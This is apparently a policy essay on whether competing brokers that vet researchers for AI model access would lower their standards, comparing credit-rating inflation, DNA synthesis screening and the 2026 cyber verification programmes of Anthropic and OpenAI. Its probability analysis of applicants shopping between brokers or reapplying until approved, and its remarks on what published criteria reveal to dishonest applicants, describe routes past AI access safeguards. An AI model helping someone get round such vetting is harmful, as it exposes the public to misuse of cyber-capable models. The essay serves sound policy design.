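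Drexler and Polacek compared bonds that life insurers bought from 2020 onwards. Investment-grade bonds with private ratings defaulted at a rate of 0.43% a year, against 0.09% for those with public ratings. Below investment grade, the rates were almost the same, at 0.80% and 0.87%. After controls for rating and type of bond, privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default overall, equivalent to about one rating notch. Among safer bonds, they were 1.3 points more likely to default, equivalent to about three notches.

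When Drexler and Polacek compared bonds with similar yields instead of similar ratings, the difference almost disappeared. Investors apparently demanded more interest on bonds that were more likely to fail, regardless of their private ratings. This is close to what Opp, Opp and Harris would predict. The insurers buying the bonds seem to have known the risks fairly well, but the capital rules were based on ratings rather than yields.

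Yields alone would have overstated the inflation. Privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more than similar bonds with the same public rating, roughly the difference between A-minus and BBB-minus. But Drexler and Polacek estimate that about 0.47 points of this gap arises because privately rated bonds are harder to sell, assuming insurers sell their entire holding of a bond. Around BBB, one notch of extra default risk adds about 0.57 points to the yield, so the two together explain most of the gap. Ratings are supposed to measure only the risk of default, so an agency that ignores how hard a bond is to sell isn't inflating its rating.

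The 1.26 points are also an average of very different cases:

| Type of bond | Extra yield with a private rating, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Publicly issued corporate bonds | 2.22 |
| Publicly issued asset-backed securities | 0.58 |
| Privately placed corporate bonds | 0.59 |
| Privately placed asset-backed securities | 0.16 (not distinguishable from zero) |

About seven in ten of the privately rated bonds in this comparison were privately placed, so the extra yield on a typical one was well below the average. The extra yield was largest for publicly issued corporate bonds, where borrowers also have a less obvious need for secrecy.

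The default results are based on only 64 defaults among privately rated bonds and 172 among publicly rated ones, and the one-notch difference for the full sample is only weakly significant. Drexler and Polacek also counted a bond as defaulted when an insurer reported it in the NAIC's lowest category. If private agencies are slow to downgrade bonds in trouble, this measure may miss some defaults.

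The Columbia study instead measured impairments, which occur when an insurer writes down a bond in its accounts because it expects to lose money on it. Privately rated bonds had more impairments than publicly rated bonds in the same NAIC category, yet agencies downgraded them less often. The researchers estimated that closing the gap between private and public ratings would raise life insurers' required capital by about $4.5 billion.

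### The agencies' reply and their rivals' interests

In a reply published by KBRA, three of its staff, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), object that an impairment is an accounting decision, not a default, and that the study counted a one-dollar loss the same as a loss of millions. The study inferred the inflation from impairments, then assumed that every private rating was two notches too high, although its strongest evidence concerned bonds below investment grade, which make up only about 10% of privately rated holdings. Even on that assumption, KBRA puts the capital shortfall at about $4 billion, only about 0.5% of the industry's capital.

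The last point is a good answer to fears of an industry-wide collapse, but an average can hide trouble at the few insurers that use private ratings most. The objection about bonds below investment grade is harder to assess, because Drexler and Polacek found the opposite pattern, excess defaults only among the safer bonds. If they are right, the problem affects the larger part of the market. The two studies find inflated ratings in different parts of the market, and each relies on rare events, so they do not yet give a dependable estimate of how large the inflation is.

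Morningstar's Richard Sibthorpe made another reasonable objection, reported by The Royal Gazette, that the Columbia study groups all the agencies together. The insurers' filings it used did not identify which agency rated each bond, so one lenient agency could make the others look bad. KBRA's staff say proper tests include tracking defaults and rating changes for each agency over many years. The agencies know which bonds they rated, so they could answer much of the criticism by publishing those results for their private ratings.

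An even better test would have another assessor grade a random sample of privately rated bonds without seeing the first grade, then track the bonds' losses through a recession. Random sampling would remove the selection problem in the NAIC's comparison. Counting losses as well as defaults would be fairer to private lenders, who may recover more of their money when a borrower defaults.

The critics have commercial interests too, since Moody's and Fitch compete with the agencies whose ratings they question. When Fitch cited the NAIC's figures, a critic quoted in The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* accused it of undermining its own integrity to gain market share in private credit. Fitch replied that NAIC studies from 2022 had reached similar conclusions and that it would update its analysis if the NAIC provided new information. Smaller agencies have also suggested that the NAIC's office gains financially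 from limiting competition, according to ThinkAdvisor. These interests are a reason to rely more on the Columbia and Chicago studies than on what either group of agencies says about the other.

### What regulators have done so far

International bodies have sided with the critics. The Financial Times reports that the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, warned that private ratings seemed "systematically" inflated compared with public ones. It says the International Monetary Fund, the European Central Bank and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors global finance, were also warning about the risks, and that the withdrawn NAIC paper influenced their analysis. The warnings from these three are therefore not entirely independent confirmation of the paper's findings.

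Enforcement has been limited. The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that the SEC was scrutinising Egan-Jones, which is not a finding of misconduct.

As a first step, the NAIC has required insurers since January 2024 to file a report explaining each private rating. Without one, the insurer must treat the bond as if it were rated CCC, with a capital charge of 23.8%, according to Drexler and Polacek. Compliance was poor at first. In committee papers from August 2025, NAIC staff wrote that "a very large number" of private ratings had lacked the required report at the end of 2024, and they proposed a 90-day deadline.

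The NAIC also gained a procedure for challenging individual ratings, which took effect in January 2026. As Sonnichsen and colleagues describe it, the process starts when staff or a regulator flag a rating that looks unreasonable. If a committee of specialists agrees, insurers that hold the bond have 45 days to send information, which may be extended by another 45. The NAIC's office then makes its own full assessment. If its grade differs from the agency's by at least three notches, a group of state regulators hears both sides and votes on whether to stop the insurers from using the rating.

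The three-notch threshold is high. An overstatement of 2.74 notches, the average in the withdrawn paper, would normally pass. So would a bond rated BBB that deserves BB-plus, even though the insurer would be holding less than half the capital it should. Sonnichsen and colleagues expect regulators to use the power only in the most egregious cases. If regulators do reject a rating, an insurer that has another from an approved agency can still use that one, so an insurer with two inflated ratings could lose one and keep the benefit.

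The procedure was operational by August 2026, according to the NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force August 13, 2026, Minutes* (2026). The NAIC has promised anonymised summaries of any ratings it removes and an account each spring, so the first full year's results are due in 2027. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* that the NAIC moved in September towards further checks on insurers' ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance.

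The industry has also found new uses for ratings. A rated note feeder invests in a private credit fund and sells rated notes to insurers, which can then treat much of their stake as bonds. This usually gives them a much lower capital charge than a direct stake in the fund would. Moody's warned in October 2026 that the credit risk of these vehicles was untested, according to *Life insurers' fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny* (Rosanes, 2026).

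The NAIC is still drafting the reform most likely to change an agency's incentives, a framework for assessing the agencies themselves instead of individual bond ratings. In August 2026 it asked its staff to revise the draft with the accounting firm PwC. Until regulators can exclude an agency for being consistently too generous, the agency risks having an occasional rating rejected but can keep the clients who came to it for leniency.

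## Would competing access brokers lower their standards?

The rating agencies competed under conditions that a market in access brokers may not share. Nobody has seen such a market, so the best way to forecast its behaviour is to spell out what would have to be true for competing brokers to become lenient, and then check each part. The argument has five premises:

1. Strict standards cost researchers something.
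2. Researchers can choose their broker.
3. A broker's survival depends on how many researchers it places, on grants, or on continued access to models.
4. Failures come to light late, or nobody can trace them to one broker.
5. Nobody checks the broker's approvals afterwards.

The argument holds only if all five conditions are met. A researcher with only one broker to ask cannot reward leniency, even if that broker is slow, and a lenient broker does little damage if the developer catches its mistakes. Mortgage ratings before 2008 came close to meeting all five.

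### What strict standards cost researchers

Vetting takes time, and security rules make work harder. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use with outside inspectors, including accounts that expire automatically, document rooms on the company's premises, escorts and personnel screening. A researcher who teaches every week or lives in another country may not be able to work on site.

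Delay may be the biggest drawback of strict vetting, because models go out of date quickly. Suppose a strict broker takes six weeks to vet an applicant, a lenient one takes one week, and the developer replaces the model after six months. The extra five weeks are almost a fifth of the model's life. Slow vetting is already a problem where developers do it themselves. Harrington and Vermeulen cite a finding by Longpre and colleagues that developers may have backlogs partly because they devote few resources to selecting researchers. A quick broker would therefore attract even honest applicants.

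But a broker's strict checks can also benefit researchers, much as S&P's harder test benefited the safer insurers in the 1990s. A developer may open a model's internals only to people vetted by a broker it trusts. A researcher who needs that access might accept six weeks of checks, while one who only wants to send the model questions would go to the quicker broker. This kind of competition would do little harm as long as the quicker broker could offer only shallow access. It would become dangerous if that broker used its long list of clients to bargain for deeper access.

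### Who gets to choose

Researchers could choose between brokers under some designs but not others. Liang and colleagues proposed a single review board, which would give researchers no choice. Longpre and colleagues proposed giving several organisations access keys to share with researchers. A well-connected researcher might belong to three of these organisations' networks and get three chances at access, while an unknown researcher might get none.

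There would probably not be many brokers. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that few people have the expertise to judge such applications, and they expect existing specialist bodies to do the job. That is only a little reassuring, since rating shopping occurred with only three agencies.

Each developer could also appoint one broker for its own models. A researcher who has to study a particular model would then have no other broker to use, which would remove the pressure to please researchers. But the developer could replace a broker that caused it trouble, much as a bank can choose who rates its bonds.

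### Access as a form of payment

A broker that earned a fee for each approval would have the same incentive to approve that rating agencies had, because it would earn nothing from a refusal. Charging for every application would help, but the broker would still lose business by refusing researchers, who would not come back and might warn their colleagues.

Brokers funded by grants may still have a reason to lower their standards, because a funder can easily count the researchers a broker has placed but not the leaks that careful vetting prevented. A broker that placed 200 people last year will look better in a renewal application than one that placed 80, rejected 120, and can't prove that those 120 were risky.

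The staff of a nonprofit broker may care enough about the risks to lose clients rather than lower their standards. Standards across the market could still fall as those clients moved to a more lenient broker.

A broker also depends on developers for the models it offers. As long as developers provide access voluntarily, they can withdraw it and leave the broker with no service. The broker therefore has an incentive to please them, much as if they were paying it, even if it never receives any money from them. The AI Evaluator Forum's demand that evaluators accept no payment that depends on their findings would not obviously cover continued access, and a large public endowment would not obviously remove the incentive.

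Some evidence suggests that developers use this power. Harrington and Vermeulen report that in 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute could not get access to models before their release, although companies had promised it. A government body has far more standing than a new nonprofit broker would. However, Hurel and colleagues report that the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, had assessed 30 models by the end of 2025.

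Developers can also influence research without refusing anyone. OpenAI and Cohere tell applicants which research areas interest them most, and Harrington and Vermeulen think this may affect what researchers choose to study. A broker that wants to keep its access might start telling applicants the same thing.

### Late and untraceable failures

A broker's mistake should be easier to trace than a rating agency's, because each login belongs to a named person whom a particular broker approved. Charnock and colleagues describe audit trails that record who connected to a server, which files they opened and what they did there. If a researcher copies a model, the broker cannot blame outside conditions the way a rating agency could blame the housing market for a bad rating.

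Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Logs would not show this, so if a competitor's model turns out suspiciously similar a year later, nobody will be able to tell which access approval was responsible.

Serious failures would also be rare, so it would be hard to tell a careful broker from a careless one. Suppose every broker sees ten unsuitable applicants in five years. Careful brokers wrongly approve 5% of them and careless brokers 20%, and one false approval in ten leads to harm that somebody notices. After five years, 95% of the careful brokers and 82% of the careless ones would still have a clean record. If the two kinds were equally common, about a fifth of the brokers with a visible failure would be careful but unlucky. Under these conditions, the future profit a broker would lose if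 exposed (its reputation rent) does little to restrain it.

### Whether the developer would check

The premise that nobody checks is the weakest of the five. A developer loses directly if someone steals its model, and it has security staff and records of how people use its systems. It can reject an applicant a broker has approved, or close an account with odd activity. Few investors had anything comparable in 2006.

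Still, a developer would use a broker partly to avoid this work. Charnock and colleagues note that a company may have nobody with the experience, or nobody with the time, to run such safeguards. If the developer repeats all the vetting, the broker saves it little work. The developer also regains the final say over who studies its models, which an independent broker was supposed to take away.

The developer also bears only part of the loss when someone misuses its model. If someone used a model to attack a hospital's computers, most of the harm would fall on people with no connection to the developer. So even a developer that checks carefully may check less than the public would want.

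A law could weaken the developer's checks further. Harrington and Vermeulen think governments may have to make outside access compulsory, and point to Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets vetted researchers request data from large online platforms. A platform can refuse only if it lacks the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. If a similar rule applied to AI models, developers could reject an applicant only on narrow grounds. A broker's approval would then resemble an official rating, which brings the same benefits whichever agency issued it.

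### Researchers and developers pull in different directions

Before 2008, clients pressed credit rating agencies almost entirely for higher grades. An access broker would have to satisfy both researchers and developers, who want different things.

| Standard | What researchers would tend to want | What developers would tend to want |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on applicants | Quick and light | Thorough |
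| Security during the work | Few restrictions | Many restrictions, at the researcher's expense |
| Range of research admitted | Wide, including critical work | Work that suits the company |
| Demands on the developer | Deep access, plenty of time, freedom to publish | Shallow access, little staff time, some control over publication |

A broker that depended mainly on researchers would be tempted to vet them too quickly. One that depended mainly on developers might be excellent at security but still do its job badly, by turning away the developers' critics and requesting very little access for everyone else. It would make fewer false approvals but more false refusals, so an observer who looked only at leaks would consider it the best broker in the market.

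Developers have understandable reasons to want this. Charnock and colleagues note that a company's reputation would suffer if worrying behaviour in its model became public, and that longer evaluations tie up staff and can interfere with release dates. Hurel and colleagues quote a warning from other researchers that overly strict access policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research". A broker can easily use security as an excuse to refuse a critic, because the danger is real and the broker can say that the details are confidential.

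The inequality for rating catering also applies to unfair refusals, with the developer's goodwill in place of the extra fee. Unfair refusals are hard to notice, so the chance of exposure is very small. Suppose the broker would lose 20 if exposed in either case, and has a 10% chance of being caught after a reckless approval but only a 1% chance after an unfair refusal. The expected loss is 2 for the approval and 0.2 for the refusal, so a favour worth a tenth as much is enough to tempt the broker to refuse unfairly.

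Brokers could also compete by asking developers for less. One broker might insist on three weeks with a model's internals and the right to publish, while another accepts three days of plain queries. A developer that works with the second can still truthfully announce that an independent organisation arranges outside access to its models. The second broker might not break any rule. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues observe, does not specify what this means in practice.

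Some developers would not choose the most lenient broker. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies often arrange outside assessments that no law requires, which suggests they see some value in them. A developer that wants to find its model's flaws before its customers do has a reason to prefer a demanding broker. But it can change its mind when a study becomes embarrassing, and a broker that depends on that developer will know this.

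Competition among brokers for developers' favour seems more likely to reduce the independence and depth of outside research than to weaken security. Competition for researchers is the greater threat to vetting, and the damage depends on how many brokers a determined applicant can try.

### One approval is enough

An investor who distrusts a bond's lone AAA rating can offer less for the bond, but access to a model usually isn't reduced to reflect similar doubts. A researcher whom four brokers refused and a fifth approved gets the same access as one whom all five would have approved. Shopping around can therefore get an unsuitable researcher everything they asked for, while it gets a bond issuer only a somewhat flattering grade.

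Suppose five brokers each wrongly approve 5% of unsuitable applicants, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five reject an unsuitable applicant is 0.95 to the power of five, or 77%, so an unsuitable applicant who tries all five has a 23% chance of getting access. If one of the brokers is careless and wrongly approves 20%, that chance rises to 35%.

The four careful brokers can do little to offset the careless one. Even if all four cut their error rates from 5% to 1%, 23% of unsuitable applicants would still get in, the same share as when all five brokers had a 5% error rate. An applicant who knows which broker is careless can skip the others.

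If brokers make identical judgements, the figure stays at 5%, because they all refuse the same applicants. Real brokers would probably be somewhere in between. Suppose one unsuitable applicant in ten can fool any given broker half the time, and the other nine never fool anyone. Each broker still wrongly approves 5%, but only 9.7% get in somewhere, because the same few people account for all the mistakes.

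Having several brokers also helps suitable applicants. If each broker wrongly refuses 20% of them, and their mistakes are again independent, the chance that all five refuse the same person is 0.03%. The table shows both effects for 1,000 applicants, of whom 20 are unsuitable, if everyone keeps applying until a broker approves them.

| Brokers available | Unsuitable applicants who get in (of 20) | Suitable applicants refused everywhere (of 980) |
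|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 196 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 39 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 8 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

The second broker approves 157 suitable applicants whom the first rejected, and adds about one false approval. Going from three brokers to five adds only seven or eight suitable applicants and almost two more false approvals. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a second opinion, which one broker could provide by letting applicants appeal to reviewers who had no part in the first decision.

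Going from one broker to five makes sense in this example only if a false approval does less harm than about 55 false refusals. That could well be true if access only means querying a model at a discount, but it is much less plausible if the applicant could copy the model.

The table probably makes competition look better than it is. Honest researchers may give up after two refusals, while someone with a bad purpose may keep applying unless the brokers share records of whom they have refused. Different brokers may also refuse honest researchers for the same reason. If all five distrust anyone without a university post, an independent researcher gains nothing from applying to more than one.

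### DNA suppliers that screen their customers

The nearest precedent is companies that make DNA to order. A scientist submits a genetic sequence, and the company makes and ships the DNA. Some sequences come from dangerous pathogens, but legitimate research often needs those too, so the company has to decide whether to trust the customer. Like a broker, it can approve a dangerous customer or refuse a legitimate one, and a customer it refuses can go to another supplier.

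*Screening State of Play* (2024) describes how companies usually screen DNA orders, based on 18 interviews with suppliers and others in the field. The company checks who the customer is and whether they belong to a trusted organisation with a legitimate use for the DNA. It also compares the sequence with known pathogen sequences, and a person reviews any match. If something still looks wrong, the company asks the customer about their work and safety procedures, then fills or cancels the order.

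*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) notes that a malicious person may work at a legitimate institution or pose as a qualified researcher. Such a person could pass these checks. Most suppliers would accept someone with real credentials, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Access brokers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent for the same reason.

Writers on DNA synthesis have long worried that screening orders puts companies at a disadvantage. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (2017) explained that the price of DNA kept falling while the cost of screening stayed about the same, so screening took up a growing share of a company's costs. Most of the screening cost came from unclear orders, which a highly trained person had to judge. *Safety by design* (2023) made the same point and added that no country legally required screening yet.

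*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026) cites a modest-looking cost of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking customers' legitimacy. A company with 100,000 such orders a year would spend £95,000, and how much that matters would depend on its margins. The same paper calls cost a major barrier and says that adoption of screening remains limited. The cost gives suppliers a motive to cut corners, but a motive is weaker evidence than the behaviour seen at emissions garages, where drivers did leave after their cars failed.

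The behaviour of the larger suppliers counts against a simple race to the bottom. According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026), suppliers began screening in the late 2000s, before the market as a whole expected it, because they were concerned about biological risks, their reputations and possible regulation. Several of the largest formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common protocol. Hopkins says this was meant to reduce "venue shopping", in which a buyer tries one supplier after another until one sells without screening.

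The protocol's written rules are fairly strict. According to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (2019), members supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine government laboratories, universities, nonprofit institutes and companies that are demonstrably doing legitimate research. But the protocol was voluntary, its members had updated it only once in its first decade, and it did not bind companies outside the consortium.

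As a result, some companies screen carefully and others do not. That is better than if they had all stopped screening, but the benefit is limited because a buyer needs only one willing supplier. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a goal that more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers by 2030. Even if that goal is met, up to a fifth of suppliers might not screen both.

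Monrad and colleagues also want policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. This conflicts with the usual remedy for lax certifiers, which is to publish their records so that careful users can avoid them. A public ranking of access brokers would show unsuitable applicants, as well as developers, which brokers are lax.

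In some ways, DNA suppliers face a harder problem than access brokers would. A supplier loses a sale whenever it refuses a customer, while a broker funded by grants may lose nothing immediately. A supplier also can't take back DNA it has shipped, but a developer can close a researcher's account. Finally, suppliers see only their own customers. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) reports that they generally promise not to share information about customers or orders with third parties, and that some consider this promise critical to their business. Researchers from every broker would use the same developer's systems, so the developer could notice someone who applied through two of them. The developer loses these advantages if it gives researchers the model files, as Meta did with LLaMA.

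### The rules for DNA orders in late 2026

The first US government guidance on nucleic acid screening, issued in 2010, was voluntary. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how screening later became a condition of federal research funding, until an executive order in May 2025 called that requirement into question. In most countries, enforcement depends mainly on export controls. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2025) explains that under these laws a supplier faces penalties only if regulators find that it sent dangerous material abroad without a licence. A careless sale to a customer in the same country may therefore carry no penalty.

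The US funding rule of 2024 let gene synthesis suppliers vouch for their own compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) blamed this for dangerous gaps and called for "market-driven" checks by third parties. Outside checks would be an improvement, but if suppliers could choose their assessors, the assessors would have the same incentive as rating agencies to lower their standards to win clients.

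On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a DNA screening policy that gives the central role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) sets out the main terms. Anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, through a screening service that NIST has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will run realistic tests on both the suppliers and the screening services. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and NIST's part depends on funding.

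The policy also gives universities a strong reason to insist on a certified supplier, even a slower or more expensive one. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. The government will publish a list of certified suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026).

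The gap is in privately funded work. According to an estimate in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026), a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. It also notes that, according to the policy's own preamble, responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip screening.

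Congress could extend the rules to every supplier, and two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, are possible starting points. The House bill was introduced on August 31, 2026, and then went to committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole US market. Their support fits the claim that being strict loses them business, since a company that already screens gains when its competitors must screen too. They may also hope that new rules will burden smaller competitors, and Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own benefit, among the risks.

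Funders could attach a similar condition to research on AI models, for example by suspending a university's grants if its staff used an unapproved broker. That would make most academics prefer a careful broker, but it wouldn't affect applicants who have neither a grant nor a university affiliation.

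## What AI access programmes and hired auditors show so far

Two developments in 2026 partially test how AI gatekeepers behave under competition. AI companies opened rival programmes that verify security professionals and give them stronger models with fewer restrictions, and six companies promised to hire outside auditors. The tests are only partial because neither involves an independent access broker. In the verification programmes, developers do the vetting themselves, mostly for customers who want to use a model rather than researchers who want to study one. The auditors assess the developers and have no say over who else gets access.

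Some of the incentives are similar, though. A developer that refuses an applicant loses a customer, who may go to a competitor. An auditor that criticises a developer may lose a client, or lose access to the developer's models.

### How access widened during 2026

A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a hospital fix its systems or help a criminal break into them. Developers therefore make their public models refuse much of this work. These refusals also hinder honest security staff, so the verification programmes offer them versions that refuse less.

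OpenAI launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic did not plan to release to the public. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and adds more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, which makes a little over 50 in total. Press figures were lower, at 11 in The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* and about 40 in Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*.

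A week later OpenAI opened its own programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and gave those in the top tier a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. It presented this as a matter of principle, saying in a statement quoted in CyberScoop's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber program* that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its model was also weaker than Mythos, so each wrong approval carried less risk.

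That difference soon shrank. In May OpenAI gave vetted defenders of critical infrastructure a less restricted version of GPT-5.5. As Axios reported, the UK's AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten attempts and Mythos did so in three of ten, too small a difference to show that either model was better. A security team that Anthropic turned away could now hope to get something comparable from OpenAI.

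On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Glasswing. A week later it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class that blocked high-risk cybersecurity requests. It also offered Glasswing members the less restricted Mythos 5.

The US government then ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic took both offline. On June 26 the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI said that only about 20 customers, all approved by the Trump administration, could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the decisions involved no law, process or oversight (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

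Customers who wanted the newest models could not get around this by switching companies, because the same government was deciding for both companies. But the episode also shows how a single gatekeeper can go wrong. Fable 5 was still unavailable after the government had cleared Mythos 5, the more dangerous model. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that almost nobody in cybersecurity thought the action against Fable had a factual basis.

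OpenAI called the government's process temporary. On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing and an older scheme for security professionals into an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers.

### What applicants have to show

In July the older scheme had a single level and covered only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, which are less capable at cybersecurity than Mythos. The expanded programme includes Mythos models in every tier, but the restrictions on what they will do differ. The main rules, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, are these:

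| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Identity checks | Photo ID and sometimes a live selfie; organisations add registration details | As for organisations in Defense | The same, plus a joint review with the US government |
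| Evidence | A description of the applicant's security work | Accreditations, certifications, published work or test reports | Authority to test such systems, and a list of work that Red Team Access blocks |
| Security duties | Two-step login; software access keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, network controls, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
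| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

OpenAI also checks identity more thoroughly than a normal subscription requires. It uses an outside company, Persona, to help decide whether an account belongs to a real person doing legitimate security work, according to Biometric Update. When OpenAI expanded the programme in April, individuals could verify themselves online, companies could apply through a representative, and the most permissive features were available by invitation only. Anthropic instead publishes a list of the evidence it accepts for Red Team Access. Publishing the list makes it harder to relax the requirements for a favoured customer, but it also shows dishonest applicants what to prepare.

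Both companies want to see how people use these models. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data, with some exemptions, and OpenAI may require the same of its top tier. The Next Web pointed out that anyone who stole these records could learn about unfixed flaws. An access broker that monitored researchers would face the same risk.

Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they meet the security duties. This is a weak point in its checks, because a careless applicant may attest without making sure it does. The 2024 US funding rule for synthetic DNA had the same weakness.

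Anthropic's vetting for Red Team Access also depends partly on other certifiers. An in-house testing team can support its application with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report, both issued by security assessors that its company hires. If those assessors became more lenient to win clients, Anthropic's vetting would weaken even if its rules stayed the same. The risk is limited because the team must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and show certifications or past work.

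Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days. If each review wrongly approved 5% of unsuitable applicants and the reviews were independent, an unsuitable applicant who applied four times would have a 19% chance of getting in, close to the 23% chance with five separate brokers. But one company's reviews should be far from independent, because its reviewers can look up earlier applications and see whether the applicant's story has changed.

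### One portal for three rival clouds

Many companies use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which compete to sell cloud computing. If each decided who qualified for fewer restrictions, a firm that Google refused could ask Amazon. The three companies would then have the same reason to be lenient as garages that compete to test vehicle emissions.

Anthropic avoids this by deciding eligibility itself. A customer of any of the three clouds must open an Anthropic account, link its cloud account to prove that it controls that account, and apply through Anthropic's Verification Portal. An approved customer can link more cloud accounts without applying again. The clouds can still compete on price and service but cannot offer an easier route to approval.

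A cloud service with weaker monitoring can even lose business under this arrangement. The programme normally requires that people can review automated safety warnings, which Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet allow. Until that changes, only organisations exempt from data retention can take part through Bedrock.

Security firms that work for clients are closer to brokers. Under Anthropic's rules, an approved firm needs separate permission for each service it offers, and its clients may receive only finished work that its staff have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts some defensive products that run the model in the background, but not yet any that let customers prompt the model themselves. Anthropic explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the risk is much lower when a user receives only a specific output, such as a patch, because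 a malicious user cannot steer the model. An intermediary can therefore choose its own clients but cannot give them direct access to the model.

This design works only because all the routes lead to the same company's models. A firm that Anthropic refuses can still apply to OpenAI, and it needs only one approval. Independent brokers serving several developers would face a similar limit, because a developer could make one broker responsible for access to its own models but not to comparable models elsewhere.

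The developer also keeps control under this design. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects like it. Six months later, Anthropic was still deciding who got access to its models, and the US government was involved only in the top tier.

### Whether competition loosened the checks

In April only organisations that Anthropic had picked could use Mythos. By October a freelance bug hunter with a paid Claude subscription could apply with a passport and a description of their work, and expect an answer in about two days. This looks like the fall in standards in the ratings market when issuers could choose among more agencies. Anthropic and OpenAI also had commercial reasons to admit more people. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that selective access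 let both companies earn money from their restricted models while they considered going public.

But the bug hunter does not get the same abilities as the April partners. Defense Access lets someone confirm that a flaw is real, but writing attack tools requires Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals and has much stricter checks. Anthropic split up the abilities and asked less of applicants for the safer ones, whereas competition that drove down standards should lead companies to ask less for the same abilities.

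The timing does not fit a simple race either. OpenAI started its programme two months before Glasswing, although it was probably no coincidence that it expanded the programme a week after Anthropic's announcement. In that announcement, Anthropic had already mentioned an upcoming verification programme for professionals and a goal of making models like Mythos widely available. Anthropic was therefore already planning to admit more people when OpenAI expanded its programme, though competition may have made Anthropic move faster.

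Defenders also needed these models. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic supplied that figure and benefits from a large one, but even a fraction of it would make many organisations want to check their own software. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools.

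The claim that better safeguards made wider access possible is harder to judge, because an outsider could not tell from Anthropic's announcements how much the safeguards had improved and how much Anthropic had changed its view of the risk. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level cyber abilities to everyone. Seven days later it released Fable 5. The release is compatible with the earlier statement, because Fable blocked most of the dangerous work instead of trying to separate good uses from bad, and Anthropic accepted that this would also block some legitimate requests.

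Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. This reasonably supports admitting more defenders quickly, but it also means that refusing a dangerous applicant achieves less, since the applicant could soon get a similar model elsewhere. Each developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, standards fall even though none of them set out to win customers by being lenient.

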